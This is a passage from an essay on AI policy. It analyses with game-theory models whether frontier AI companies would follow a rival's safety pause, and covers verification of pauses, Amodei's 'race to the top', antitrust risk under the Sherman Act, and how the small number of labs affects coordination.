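In one example the limits are 0.5 and 1, and *h* is 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of its rival scores 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it slows down but the rival never does. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the paper's formulas imply a score of about 0.370. The leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers for illustration, so the threshold in the real industry could be much higher or lower.

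In this model, a rival's example matters only when the hazard, *h*, is in a middle range. When *h* is low, no company follows the example, and when it is high enough, companies have reason to slow down without one. A warning sign could raise companies' estimates of *h* from the low range into the middle one, and a visible slowdown could then persuade each company that the others will slow down too.

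Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar middle range for two states racing to build superintelligence. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and measure the cost of that loss in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

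- Below a cost of about 0.76, both race.
- Between 0.76 and 2.16, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

It is harder to get both states to pause when they are unequal. A leader that would have an 88% chance of winning an even contest still prefers to pause, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing unless the harm from losing control would exceed about 2.1.

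### Promises to pause if others do

A company can try to avoid the situation in the second table by promising to pause if its rivals do. Anthropic's June statement is close to such a promise. OpenAI's charter has an older one, which Felstead (2025) discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. OpenAI promises that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter doesn't define which projects would qualify.

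Two companies that will each pause after the other can both keep going forever without breaking their word, like a street where every household is waiting for one departure. They need a common date or trigger. They also need to detect cheating quickly. Suppose both companies in the second table agree to pause for ten months, and one secretly continues. If the other notices after two months and resumes its own work, the cheat averages

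(2 × 4 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 1.6,

which is less than the 2 it would have scored by keeping its promise. If detection takes four months, the average is 2.2 and cheating pays. With these scores, a rival has to notice within a third of the pause. Fast verification therefore turns the second table into one like the first, in which pausing is the better choice as long as the other company pauses too.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion about firms that can hide new models until release. In part of the middle range, mutual restraint lasts only if rivals find out about a new model soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When these firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that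 the other will stop first.

Verification may also get harder during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries deciding whether to hold back or race. Each scores 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds. An agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains by cooperating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up or pull ahead, and the less time the other country would have to respond. In the main example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

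Gan's model is more favorable to a leader that stops first. A country six months ahead could stop for a year before its follower caught up, because the follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's advances and would have fewer and fewer left to absorb. The leader could use some of that year to see whether the follower responds. All these figures depend on assumed values.

### The race to the top

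Amodei's hopes depend on customers and recruits as well as agreements. In his "Race to the Top" theory, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes its rivals to adopt it. The term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can use published safety techniques, and public analyses of risk improve outside scrutiny.

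Recruitment is the most specific part of the theory. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can influence others more but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

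This is one participant's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible, and a recent case fits it. On the day in September when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI had already been working with outside investigators, so it may have needed little persuasion.

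It is less clear that recruits and customers would spread a pause. Suppose they add 1.5 to the score of whichever company in the second table pauses first. Pausing alone then scores 1.5 and continuing scores 1, so one company pauses. Its rival doesn't follow, because it scores 4 by continuing and 2 by pausing too. The pause spreads only if people turn away from the company that continues. If that lowers its score by 2.5, continuing scores 1.5 and following becomes the better choice. Recruits who turn a company down over its safety practices do hurt it in this way. But some of the best researchers may want to work wherever the newest models are, and customers may buy the most capable model.

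Karpf objects to the whole approach, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. Amodei does ask for legislation, but Karpf replies that Anthropic has consistently supported only rules that give it an advantage. The objection is mainly to who sets the pace, since the industry could end up moving at the speed that suits Anthropic even if rivals copy it as Amodei expects.

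### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. The table gives Felstead's assessment of four designs that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

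| Design | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails safety tests | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company hires the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails | In between |
| Legal requirement | A law orders the pause | None |

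Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that the companies made an agreement. A safety defence might not protect them, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

Copying a rival is legally much safer than agreeing with it to act together, since American courts have held that competitors who merely react to each other are not conspiring. Competition law therefore lets companies respond to social cues but discourages the promises that could make a rival's pause worth joining.

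Even public cues now carry some legal risk. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, in a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Whatever the court decides, lawyers may now advise companies to say less about why they are pausing, which would make a pause a weaker cue.

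AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

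A law requiring a pause would largely remove the problem, because obeying it isn't a conspiracy. A fine of 2.5 for continuing would also change the payoffs in the second table, making pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. Nobody would then need to see a rival pause first, though legislators might still want to see another country pass such a law before they did.

### How few companies there are

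AI has only a handful of leading developers, so each can watch all the others, and one company's pause makes up a large share of the behavior its rivals see. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that adding labs to a race makes each one less willing to slow down.

In a small group, a holdout can also stop the chain more easily. Among five companies, the chain stops at three if the last two will each pause only after seeing four others do so. The half of a street that evacuates is safe even if the other half stays, but if three of five AI companies pause, the other two can still build the dangerous system and may have more customers to pay for it.

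Companies that are behind are probably the most likely to hold out, because they have the most to gain from a leader's pause, as in the unequal race between states. September's endorsements give little reassurance, because they came from companies at or near the front, which gave up almost nothing by endorsing. Chinese developers and their government would also have to join, which Amodei treats as a separate and harder step.

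### What rivals would copy

A rival can copy a company's safety practices without also slowing down. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing labs have a 75.0% chance of causing a catastrophe. This falls to 53.6% if every lab has to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety while still racing, and to 4.1% if the labs coordinate their pace. The model's numbers are assumptions, but the gap between these two results is a reason not to count every copied practice as much of a success. The practices that spread most easily may be those that don't slow the race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which people gain by cooperating as long as others do, as in the first table.

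Slowing down can also increase the danger if only the leader does it. In Gan's model, a cap on the leader's monthly risk reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader most when its systems are very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up when doing so is most dangerous.
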